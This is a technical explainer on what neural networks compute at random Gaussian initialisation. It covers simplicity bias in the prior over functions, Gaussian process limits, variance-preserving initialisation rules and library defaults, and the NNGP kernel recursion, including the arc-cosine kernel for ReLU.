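# Neural networks at random Gaussian initialisation: the functions they compute before training and what these predict

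## What an untrained network computes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another, such as a score for each object the image might show. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. Before training, practitioners usually draw the parameters at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so the network already computes a definite function before it has been fitted to any data. Some functions turn up in these draws far more often than others. Which functions are common depends on the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are, how they connect and what each one does.

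### The layer equation

The simplest architecture is the fully connected network, also known as the multilayer perceptron. Its neurons sit in layers, and each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, which gives its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to the result. For a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of N neurons each, the whole computation is

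$$z_i^{(1)}(x) = b_i^{(1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(1)} x_j, \qquad z_i^{(\ell+1)}(x) = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\, \phi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\big), \quad \ell = 1,\dots,L.$$

In the equation above, W denotes the weights, b the biases, N the width and L the depth, which counts only the hidden layers. The last pre-activation, z^(L+1), is the network's output. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, depth also includes the output layer, so a network with L = 1 here has depth 2 there.

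If φ were linear, the whole network would compute a single linear function. Two common nonlinear choices are the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), which maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. They behave differently as the weights grow. Doubling the input of a ReLU always doubles its output, whereas tanh is nearly linear for inputs of magnitude well below 1 and nearly flat for inputs well above it.

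Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the starting point can affect the result.

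If all the parameters started at zero, every neuron in a layer would perform the same computation, and the layer would behave as if it had one neuron. Drawing the parameters independently at random breaks that symmetry. In the standard scheme, each weight has mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the neuron (n in the first layer), and each bias has mean zero and variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the weighted sum from growing with the number of inputs. The Gaussian shape is mostly a convenience. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, using another zero-mean weight distribution with the same variance changes the results for a wide network only by an amount of order 1/N.

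### From random weights to random functions

A network's weights and biases, written together as θ, determine the function f_θ that it computes. Drawing θ at random therefore draws a function at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the rule that takes θ to f_θ the parameter-function map.

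Many settings of θ give the same function if we look only at the network's yes-or-no labels. Changing one weight slightly generally changes the raw output a little, but a label changes only if the output crosses a threshold. The post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* uses the example of sorting 100 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. A function on those images is a string of 100 labels, and there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible strings. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−30. In ten million random draws of a network with two hidden layers, some individual labellings had probabilities as high as 0.05.

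The quantity in question is the prior over functions, P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write it as an integral over the parameters:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Here p(θ) is the density from which the parameters are drawn, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 where the network computes f and 0 elsewhere. The integral is the share of parameter space, weighted by this density, in which the network computes f. It is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs, since two networks that agree on 100 images may disagree on the next one.

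A common test case is the Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. There are 2^n strings and 2^(2^n) functions, or about 3 × 10^38 functions for n = 7. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the n = 7 case using a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and 2,001 parameters in total. P(f) is therefore an integral over 2,001 dimensions, which they estimated by sampling the parameters many times and counting how often each function appeared. The frequent functions tended to have short descriptions, which is known as simplicity bias.

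### A case small enough to solve by hand

A single neuron with two binary inputs, no bias and a threshold in place of φ outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Input 00 always gets the label 0. The labels of 10, 01 and 11 depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ respectively.

The weights (w₁, w₂) define a point in the plane. The Gaussian density is the same in every direction, so the probability of a function is the angle of the wedge in which the neuron computes it, divided by 360 degrees. The lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0 cut the plane into six wedges, two of 90 degrees and four of 45.

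| Inputs labelled 1 | Function | Weights | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | always 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 10 | x₁ and not x₂ | 0 < w₁ < −w₂ | 1/8 |
| 01 | x₂ and not x₁ | 0 < w₂ < −w₁ | 1/8 |
| 10, 11 | x₁ | w₁ > −w₂ > 0 | 1/8 |
| 01, 11 | x₂ | w₂ > −w₁ > 0 | 1/8 |
| 10, 01, 11 | x₁ or x₂ | both positive | 1/4 |

The other ten Boolean functions of two bits have probability zero. Eight of them label 00 as 1. The other two are "exclusive or", which would need two positive weights with a negative sum, and "and", which would need two non-positive weights with a positive sum.

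Adding up the table by the number of 1s gives a probability of 1/4 each for zero, one, two and three. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the same holds for n inputs, where the number of strings labelled 1 takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^−n. In their proof, they draw the sizes of the weights first and the signs afterwards. All 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, and for given sizes each pattern produces a different number of 1s. With |w₁| > |w₂|, for example, the patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give three, two, one and zero.

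Because every count of 1s is equally likely, the probabilities of individual functions are very uneven. Only one function has no 1s, so it has probability 2^−n, while the n functions that this neuron can compute with exactly one 1 have a combined probability of 2^−n. For n = 7, the constant function has probability 1/128, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 under a uniform choice among all Boolean functions.

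With three input bits, the neuron can compute 32 of the 256 Boolean functions. "Always 0" and "at least one input bit is 1" each have probability 1/8. The others have probability 1/24 or 1/48, except those that output 1 on three or four of the eight possible inputs. Among the functions that output 1 on four inputs, those that copy one input bit each have probability 0.027, while others, such as the one that outputs 1 on 010, 001, 011 and 111, have probability 0.015. This difference depends on the weights being Gaussian. If they are drawn uniformly from a cube, all six functions that output 1 on four inputs have probability 1/48. The theorem about counts still holds in that case, because it requires only that flipping the sign of any weight does not change the distribution.

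These results depend on two details of the set-up, the missing bias and the coding of the inputs. Mingard and colleagues found that with a bias term, "always 0" and "always 1" each approach probability 1/2 as the bias variance grows. If the bits are −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1, every input has an opposite that gets the opposite label, so exactly half the labels are 1 in every draw (ties aside) and the preference for lopsided functions disappears. Mingard and colleagues also report that adding hidden layers quickly restores the preference.

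### Gaussian processes

For real-valued outputs, the corresponding distribution is over curves or surfaces. The mean and variance of a Gaussian variable determine its distribution. Several variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them is Gaussian, and their means, variances and covariances then determine their joint distribution. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

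A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function can be thought of as an infinitely long vector indexed by the input x (Cambridge course notes, *Gaussian Processes*). A mean function m(x) and a covariance function k(x, x′), also called the kernel, specify the process. The standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, by Rasmussen and Williams (2006).

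As a one-dimensional example, take a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The height of the curve at any single x is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. Heights at x = 0 and x = 0.1 have correlation 0.995, so the curve changes little between them. The correlation falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and to 0.01 at a distance of 3, where the heights are nearly independent. A draw from this process is a smooth curve that varies above and below zero, with bends about one unit apart. A kernel that fell off faster with distance would give a more jagged curve.

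The threshold neuron fits this description exactly. Its weighted sum before the threshold is a Gaussian process with kernel σ_w² x·x′/n, and the label is the sign of that process. The weighted sums for inputs 10 and 11 have correlation 1/√2, the cosine of 45°. Two zero-mean jointly Gaussian variables with correlation cos α have different signs with probability α/180°, which is 1/4 here. This matches the table, where the labels of 10 and 11 differ only for "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂", each with probability 1/8. With hidden layers, the output is no longer exactly a Gaussian process because it involves products of random weights, but Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer approaches one as its width grows.

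### Two averages

A claim about what a random network does "on average" can refer to an average over draws of the weights with the input fixed, or an average over random inputs with the network fixed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use terms from statistical physics, calling the first average annealed and the second quenched.

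The average over networks and the average over inputs can differ a good deal. For networks with one wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons, no biases, σ_w² = 2 and many inputs, the average output over networks is zero at any fixed input, since each output weight v_j is as likely to be negative as positive. When a fixed network receives standard Gaussian inputs, hidden neuron j, with weight vector w_j, has an average activation of |w_j|/√(2π), so the network's average output is Σ v_j|w_j|/√(2π). This average varies across networks with a standard deviation of about 0.8, compared with about 1.4 for the output itself. A typical random network of this kind therefore has a constant offset, which averaging over networks cancels out.

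Variances can mislead in the same way. If each network outputs a single random constant whatever the input, the variance over weights can be arbitrarily large, while the variance over inputs to any one network is zero. Telling such networks from useful ones requires comparing outputs on pairs of inputs, as the kernel does.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 random sequences to an untrained transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and recorded which token (a word or piece of a word) it ranked first as the next one. The most common one appeared 58.5 times as often as the most common token would if tokens were chosen uniformly at random. A different random seed produced a different most common token, and the effect was much weaker in a small model of the LLaMA-2 design. Although individual networks can favour a token, no token has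 an advantage on average over all draws of the weights, including the token embeddings, because the weights are drawn the same way for every token.

### What the analysis is for

Researchers study the initial state for three purposes. The oldest and most practical is to choose an initialisation from which training works. If each layer shrinks or enlarges its signals by a constant factor, the output of a deep network vanishes or explodes before training starts, and the gradients can do the same during backpropagation. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that people who train large models often see initialisation only as a way to keep optimisation stable.

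Another purpose is to explain why trained networks generalise, meaning they do well on examples outside the training set. A large network can usually fit its training data in a huge number of ways, most of which do badly on other examples. In Mingard's *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), a network with about 4,000 parameters, trained on five points, learned a smooth curve in every run, although it could also fit a much more complicated one when extra points forced it to. One proposed explanation is that training tends to find functions with a large P(f), and that these are often simple. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a related theorem that disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space correspond to functions that much narrower networks also compute.

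Training is not a random draw and may erase whatever the initial state favoured. Das and colleagues tested how the overall scale of the initial weights affects a nine-layer image classifier. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points with the initial scale, even though every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. Under a well-tuned standard recipe, the difference was zero. The effect of the initial scale therefore depends on how the network is trained, but these results don't show whether the preference among functions fades along with it.

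The third purpose, which is newer, is to learn how to work out a network's behaviour from its weights. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs, which is a poor way to find behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases. Random networks are a natural place to start because they have no structure from training and their statistics are known. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of a given random network without running it on any inputs. For wide enough networks, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

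## Choosing the variance of the weights

The usual rules for initialisation come from following a single input through the network and requiring that its signal neither vanish nor explode.

### Why the variance must scale as 1/N

Take a neuron with n inputs x₁, …, x_n, no bias, and independent weights of mean zero and variance v. The square of its weighted sum contains a term W_jW_kx_jx_k for every pair of inputs. On averaging over the weights, every term with j ≠ k vanishes and every term with j = k leaves v x_j², so

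$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = v\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2 = n v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2 .$$

A neuron with n inputs and weights of variance v multiplies the mean squared signal by nv. If v is fixed, this factor is ten times larger for a neuron with 1,000 inputs than for one with 100. Setting v = σ_w²/n, with σ_w² constant, removes the dependence on n.

For example, weights with a standard deviation of 0.05 give nv = 0.04 at width 16, 0.16 at width 64 and 0.64 at width 256. Even at width 256, at most 0.64^20, or about 1/7,500, of the signal's variance remains after 20 layers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports such a collapse in 20 layers of tanh neurons. With v = 1/n, the variances after 20 layers were 0.026, 0.023 and 0.027 at the same three widths.

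The same problem affected early image classifiers, whose designers often used a standard deviation of 0.01 for all the weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that, in one network with ten convolutional layers, this choice would make the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than under their own rule.

### The variance map

Write q_ℓ for the mean square of the pre-activations in layer ℓ. The inputs to layer ℓ+1 are the activations φ(z_j), so by the calculation above its pre-activations have variance σ_w² times the mean of φ(z_j)² over the N neurons of layer ℓ, plus σ_b² from the bias. In a very wide layer the z_j behave like independent Gaussian draws of variance q_ℓ, and the mean over neurons approaches an expectation:

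$$q_{\ell+1} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,\zeta)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) derives this variance map. The first layer has no activation function before it, so q₁ = σ_w²q₀ + σ_b², where q₀ is the mean square of the input. Replacing the average over neurons with an expectation assumes self-averaging, which means that the spread of values across the neurons of one wide network matches the spread of a single neuron's value across many random networks.

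A fixed point q* is a signal size that the map returns unchanged. If the map has slope F′ at q*, a small deviation from q* shrinks by the factor F′ in each layer. The signal then takes roughly 1/(1 − F′) layers to settle (Caesar, 2026, *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*).

### The LeCun, Glorot and He rules

For a linear network, φ(z) = z and the expectation in the map is q. Without biases, the signal keeps its size only if σ_w² = 1, so each weight has variance 1/n. This is LeCun's rule, named after Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 1998 chapter *Efficient BackProp*, which popularised it. The rule also suits tanh when signals are small, since tanh(z) ≈ z near zero. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017) extends the approach to any activation function differentiable at 0. When φ(0) = 0, the map for small signals is q′ ≈ σ_w²φ′(0)²q, so signals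 keep their size if σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)².

Training also needs gradients to travel backwards. Let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i. The chain rule gives

$$\delta_j^{(\ell)} = \phi'\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{out}}} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\,\delta_i^{(\ell+1)} .$$

In the backward pass, the sum runs over the n_out neurons that receive the signal, so each step multiplies the mean squared gradient by n_out · Var(W) · E[φ′(z)²]. With equal widths, this is the growth factor χ₁, which appears again for pairs of inputs. In the linear case, the gradient keeps its size if Var(W) = 1/n_out and the forward signal does so if Var(W) = 1/n_in, so both conditions can hold only if neighbouring layers have equal width.

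Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, proposed a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Glorot initialisation, also called Xavier initialisation, sets σ_w² = 2n_in/(n_in + n_out) in this report's notation. This is 1 when the widths are equal, 1.82 for a layer that narrows from 1,000 neurons to 100, and 0.18 for one that widens from 100 to 1,000. Some textbooks use the same names for the plain 1/n rule.

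Before 2010, researchers commonly drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), so σ_w² = 1/3. Glorot and Bengio compared this scheme with their own in tanh networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Their rule cut the test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on a task of naming overlapping shapes, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on handwritten digits.

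A ReLU is far from linear at any signal size. It sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so E[ReLU(z)²] = q/2 and the map without biases is

$$q_{\ell+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2\, q_\ell .$$

Keeping the signal constant across the layers of a ReLU network requires σ_w² = 2, or a weight variance of 2/n, which is known as the He or Kaiming rule. In the backward pass, the slope of a ReLU is 1 for half the neurons and 0 for the rest. This gives the same factor of one half as in the forward pass, so keeping the gradient constant requires Var(W) = 2/n_out. For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope a, the forward condition becomes σ_w² = 2/(1 + a²).

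He and colleagues assumed that the activations in a layer are independent of one another and that slopes are independent of incoming gradients. Nguyen (2021) made the argument rigorous in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out, the rule preserves a mean square, which differs from the variance for ReLU outputs because their mean is positive. The pre-activations have mean zero, so the factor 2 is exact for them.

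When the layers of a ReLU network differ in width, one must still choose between a variance of 2/n_in and 2/n_out. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) argues that the literature gives no clear reason to prefer either, and proposes a variance based on the geometric mean √(n_in n_out). The mismatch between the two rules doesn't compound with depth. Under the 2/n_out rule, each layer multiplies the forward signal by n_in/n_out, and the product of these ratios over many layers depends only on the first and last widths. He and colleagues found that all their models trained under either rule.

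### What goes wrong, in numbers

In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, each layer halves the mean squared pre-activation. After 20 layers it is 2^−20 of its original value, or about one millionth. The typical size of a pre-activation is the square root of this mean square, so it falls by a factor of about a thousand.

For tanh at σ_w² = 1/3, q falls from 1 to 0.13, 0.035, 0.011 and 0.0036 over the next four layers. The first drop is more than sevenfold because tanh compresses large values. Once the signal is small, tanh is nearly linear and each layer divides q by about three. The table applies the variance map to this and other settings, all starting from q = 1 without biases.

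| Activation | σ_w² | Long-run behaviour | q after 20 more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1/3 | divides by 6 per layer | 3 × 10^−16 |
| ReLU | 1 | halves per layer | 10^−6 |
| ReLU | 2 | stays constant | 1 |
| ReLU | 3 | grows by half per layer | 3,300 |
| tanh | 1/3 | divides by about 3 per layer | 8 × 10^−11 |
| tanh | 1 | falls slowly, as 1/(2ℓ) | 0.026 |
| tanh | 2 | settles | 0.62 |

The value of 0.026 for tanh at σ_w² = 1 agrees with the textbook's measurements of 0.023 to 0.027. LeCun's rule therefore makes the result independent of width. The signal in a tanh network still shrinks with depth, but much more slowly than exponentially.

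A weak signal does not always prevent training. He and colleagues trained a 22-layer ReLU network with σ_w² = 1, which made its final signals about 2,000 times smaller than under the He rule. The network still learned, but its error began to fall later than with the He rule. A 30-layer network stalled completely with σ_w² = 1 but trained under the He rule. Even then, it was less accurate than a 14-layer network, with a top-1 error of 38.56% against 33.82% on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark.

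### Scale-free and saturating activations

Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles the signal in every layer, so the factor by which the signal grows or shrinks between layers doesn't depend on its size. With depth, the signal shrinks towards zero if σ_w² is below 2, grows without bound if it is above 2, and keeps its starting size if it is exactly 2. Kaiming He and colleagues set σ_w² to 2 and trained on images with pixel values between −128 and 128. These large values persisted to the output, where they could overflow the calculation of class probabilities, so the team used smaller weights in the last layers.

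With biases, the map has a fixed point at q* = σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) when σ_w² < 2. The signal at this fixed point comes from the biases, and the input's contribution still shrinks to zero with depth. At σ_w² = 2, each layer adds σ_b² to q, so q grows linearly with depth.

Tanh behaves differently because its output never exceeds 1 in magnitude. With σ_w² > 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they approach the same steady value, q*. Wu and colleagues use σ_w² = 2.025 and σ_b² = 0.111, which give q* = 0.85. The slope of the map there is roughly 0.4, so a signal that starts too large or too small gets close to q* within a few layers. This makes tanh networks less sensitive to the scale of their inputs, but a large q* pushes many neurons into the flat parts of the function, where gradients are small.

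An activation function does not always train best with the rule matched to it. *Beyond Gaussian Initializations* (2025) reports accuracies for 20-layer networks of 512 neurons on handwritten digits, averaged over the first five epochs (passes through the training data). With tanh, the He rule reached 96.32% and the Glorot rule 94.98%. The variance map may explain this, since tanh has a steady signal at σ_w² = 2 but a fading one at σ_w² = 1. With one variant of softsign, another saturating function, the He rule reached 89.17% and the Glorot rule 95.62%.

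A variance that preserves the signal may not give the fastest learning. *Optimal Condition for Initialization Variance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives a variance from the dynamics of SGD. This variance did better than the He rule in a three-layer fully connected network, but the He rule did best in a small convolutional network, where it nearly satisfied the new condition.

All these calculations describe very wide networks. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) shows that under the He rule, signals in narrow networks still tend to vanish with depth. Caesar's Crinit rule includes a correction of order 1/N, covered later with other finite-width effects.

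### What software libraries do by default

Three common libraries initialise their fully connected layers differently by default. PyTorch's *Linear* documentation gives the old uniform range of ±1/√n for both weights and biases. Keras' *Dense layer* uses the uniform version of Glorot's rule for the weights, while Flax, a library built on JAX, uses LeCun's rule. Both set the biases to zero.

| Library | σ_w² at equal widths | σ_b² | Effect of one ReLU layer on q, ignoring biases |
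|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1/3 | 1/(3n) | divides by 6 |
| Keras | 1 | 0 | halves |
| Flax | 1 | 0 | halves |

None of the defaults in Keras, Flax and PyTorch matches the He rule, so anyone building a deep ReLU network from these layers needs to set the variance explicitly. For tanh, the Keras and Flax defaults give the slow decline shown in the earlier table, and the PyTorch default gives the threefold fall.

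PyTorch's default keeps its old range, although the source code now sets it by calling the Kaiming (He) function with a leaky slope of √5. The range is unchanged because substituting a = √5 into 2/(1 + a²) gives 1/3. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the default negative_slope for kaiming_uniform initialization of Convolution and Linear layers* explains that the developers rewrote a long-standing default in terms of the new function, and advises against reading it as a recommendation. In another thread, *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, a commenter traces the default to LeCun's 1998 chapter, but the default's variance is only a third of LeCun's 1/n.

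PyTorch's random biases can also hide the problem. In a tanh network of width 512, q settles near 1/(2n), or about 0.001, instead of falling to zero. With inputs of mean square 1, the biases contribute more than the input from about the sixth layer on. The signal there is stable in size but nearly the same for every input.

PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) provides the Glorot and He rules as separate functions, with a recommended "gain" for each activation. For a rule based on n_in, σ_w² is the square of the gain. The gain of √2 for ReLU gives the He value of 2. The gain of 5/3 for tanh gives σ_w² = 2.78, for which the steady signal is about 1.2. The functions assume the weight matrix has one row per output neuron. If the matrix is stored the other way round, they swap n_in and n_out without raising an error.

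### Checking a fresh network

These measurements need one batch of normalised inputs and, for the gradients, one backward pass. Repeating them with several random seeds shows whether a bad result comes from the setting or from an unlucky draw of the weights.

- **Mean squared pre-activation in each layer.** Compare it with the variance map. A fall or rise by a constant factor means that σ_w² is too small or too large. In a ReLU network, a factor of 1/2 suggests a Glorot or LeCun default, and 1/6 suggests PyTorch's.
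- **The distribution of activations.** Many tanh outputs near −1 or 1 mean that the weights or inputs are too large and gradients will struggle to pass. If nearly all are close to 0, the network is almost linear. About half of all ReLU outputs should be zero.
- **Gradients with respect to the pre-activations.** If they shrink towards the input, the early layers receive little signal from the loss. Gradients with respect to the weights can hide this. Glorot and Bengio found them roughly equal across layers at σ_w² = 1/3, because each is a product of a forward signal that shrinks with depth and a backward signal that shrinks in the opposite direction.
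- **Variance across inputs, neuron by neuron.** If it falls with depth while the mean square holds steady, the network is giving nearly the same response to every input. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that this happens in deep ReLU networks even under the He rule, so a healthy first reading is not enough.

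## Computing the distribution of functions for a very wide network

The variance map tracks the size of the signal at one input, but the prior over functions depends on the joint distribution of the outputs at many inputs. This distribution has no simple formula at ordinary widths. As the hidden layers widen, it approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the activation function, σ_w² and σ_b².

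### One hidden layer

Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, approached the problem from Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. A prior over weights has no direct meaning as a statement of belief, so Neal studied the prior over functions that it implies. If the weights are suitably scaled, this prior over functions approaches a reasonable limit as the number of hidden neurons grows.

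The output of a network with one hidden layer is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, \phi\big(z_j(x)\big),$$

where the output weights v_j have variance σ_w²/N. Every hidden neuron has its own input weights, bias and output weight, so the N terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms approaches a Gaussian if their variance is finite.

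For several inputs x₁, …, x_m, neuron j contributes a vector with entries v_jφ(z_j(x₁)), …, v_jφ(z_j(x_m)). The entries of one vector depend on each other because they share the weights of neuron j, but the vectors of different neurons are independent. The multivariate central limit theorem then makes the m outputs jointly Gaussian in the limit. Since this works for any finite set of inputs, the limit is a Gaussian process. It has mean zero and covariance

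$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))\big].$$

With one hidden layer, this covariance is exact at every width, and only the Gaussian shape requires a large N. If the network has several outputs, they have zero covariance because their weights are independent. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so in the limit the outputs are independent even though they share every hidden neuron. In a finite network they are dependent, because a draw with unusually large hidden activations tends to increase the magnitude of all the outputs at once.

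According to Neal, functions drawn from the limit can be smooth or Brownian (continuous but jagged at every scale), depending on the activation function and the distribution of the input weights.

### Why deep networks need a further proof

The neurons of a second hidden layer all receive the same random activations from the first. If we hold the first layer fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are independent and exactly Gaussian at any width, because each is a weighted sum with its own Gaussian weights. Their covariance is

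$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi\big(z_j^{(1)}(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z_j^{(1)}(x')\big),$$

which changes from one draw of the first layer to the next. The second layer is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. It becomes Gaussian only if the average over neurons settles to a constant as N grows.

One way around this is to let the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, so that every layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues argued this way in 2018. But in practice hidden layers have similar widths, and the order of the limits could matter. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved the result for layers that grow together.

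The proof is difficult because the terms entering a neuron in a later layer are uncorrelated but not independent. Suppose each term were sε_j, where the ε_j are independent and s is a shared random factor. These terms are uncorrelated, but their scaled sum approaches s times a Gaussian, which is not Gaussian unless the size of s is constant. The proof has to show that the earlier layers leave no such shared factor in the limit.

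Relabelling the neurons of a layer does not change their joint distribution, a property called exchangeability. Matthews and colleagues adapted a 1958 central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. For terms X₁, X₂, … whose variance tends to σ², it requires the following:

- **E[X₁X₂] = 0.** This holds because each term carries its own independent zero-mean weight.
- **E[X₁²X₂²] → σ⁴.** This excludes the common factor, since for terms sε_j the left side is larger than σ⁴ unless s² is constant.
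- **E|X₁|³ grows more slowly than √N.** This prevents a few terms from dominating the sum.

Matthews and colleagues devote most of their proof to the condition on squares, which they establish layer by layer, starting from the input. They assume that φ is continuous and that |φ(u)| ≤ c + a|u| for some constants c and a, which is true of ReLU and tanh but not of an exponential. Under these assumptions, a network of any fixed depth converges to a Gaussian process when all its hidden widths go to infinity, even at very different rates.

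Their theorem applies to a countable list of inputs, so it does not cover properties such as continuity, which depend on all the points in between. Boris Hanin later proved convergence of the whole function on any closed and bounded region. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) restates this theorem.

### The kernel recursion

The limiting kernel follows from applying the covariance formula once per layer:

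$$K^{(1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{n},$$

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big], \qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K^{(\ell)}(x,x) & K^{(\ell)}(x,x')\\ K^{(\ell)}(x,x') & K^{(\ell)}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The output of a network with L hidden layers has kernel K^(L+1). Setting x′ = x gives the variance map. For m inputs, the calculation updates an m × m matrix at each layer, and each new entry depends only on the two inputs' variances and their covariance at the previous layer. Researchers call the resulting process the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

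The expectation is an integral over two Gaussian variables, which a computer can evaluate numerically for almost any φ. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived closed forms for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units. For the error function, erf, which has a similar shape to tanh, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{erf}(u)\,\mathrm{erf}(v)] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{2k}{\sqrt{(1+2q)(1+2q')}},$$

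where q and q′ are the variances of u and v, and k is their covariance.

### The closed form for ReLU

For ReLU, let u and v have variances q and q′ and correlation cos θ. They can be built from two independent standard Gaussian variables, which define a point in the plane with distance r from the origin and angle α:

$$u = \sqrt{q}\; r\cos\alpha, \qquad v = \sqrt{q'}\; r\cos(\alpha-\theta).$$

The angle is uniform and independent of r, and E[r²] = 2. The product ReLU(u)ReLU(v) is nonzero only where both cosines are positive, which means α between θ − π/2 and π/2. Hence

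$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(u)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)] = \sqrt{qq'}\cdot 2\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha .$$

Replacing the product of cosines with ½[cos θ + cos(2α − θ)] and integrating gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(u)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)] = \frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009, along with versions for a step function and for higher powers of ReLU. Matthews and colleagues point out that the argument for using it in deep networks was faulty. Cho and Saul applied a map from inputs to features a second time, to its own output, although the output generally has a different dimension from the input. Their recursion was nevertheless correct.

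With the He variance and no biases, the variances stay constant and the correlation ρ = cos θ changes in one hidden layer to

$$\rho' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

For two inputs at right angles, ρ = 0 and θ = π/2, so the formula gives ρ′ = 1/π, or about 0.318. The correlation increases because a ReLU's output has a positive mean. When u and v are independent with variance q, the average of ReLU(u)ReLU(v) is the square of that mean, q/(2π). Dividing this by the mean square of a ReLU's output, q/2, gives 1/π.

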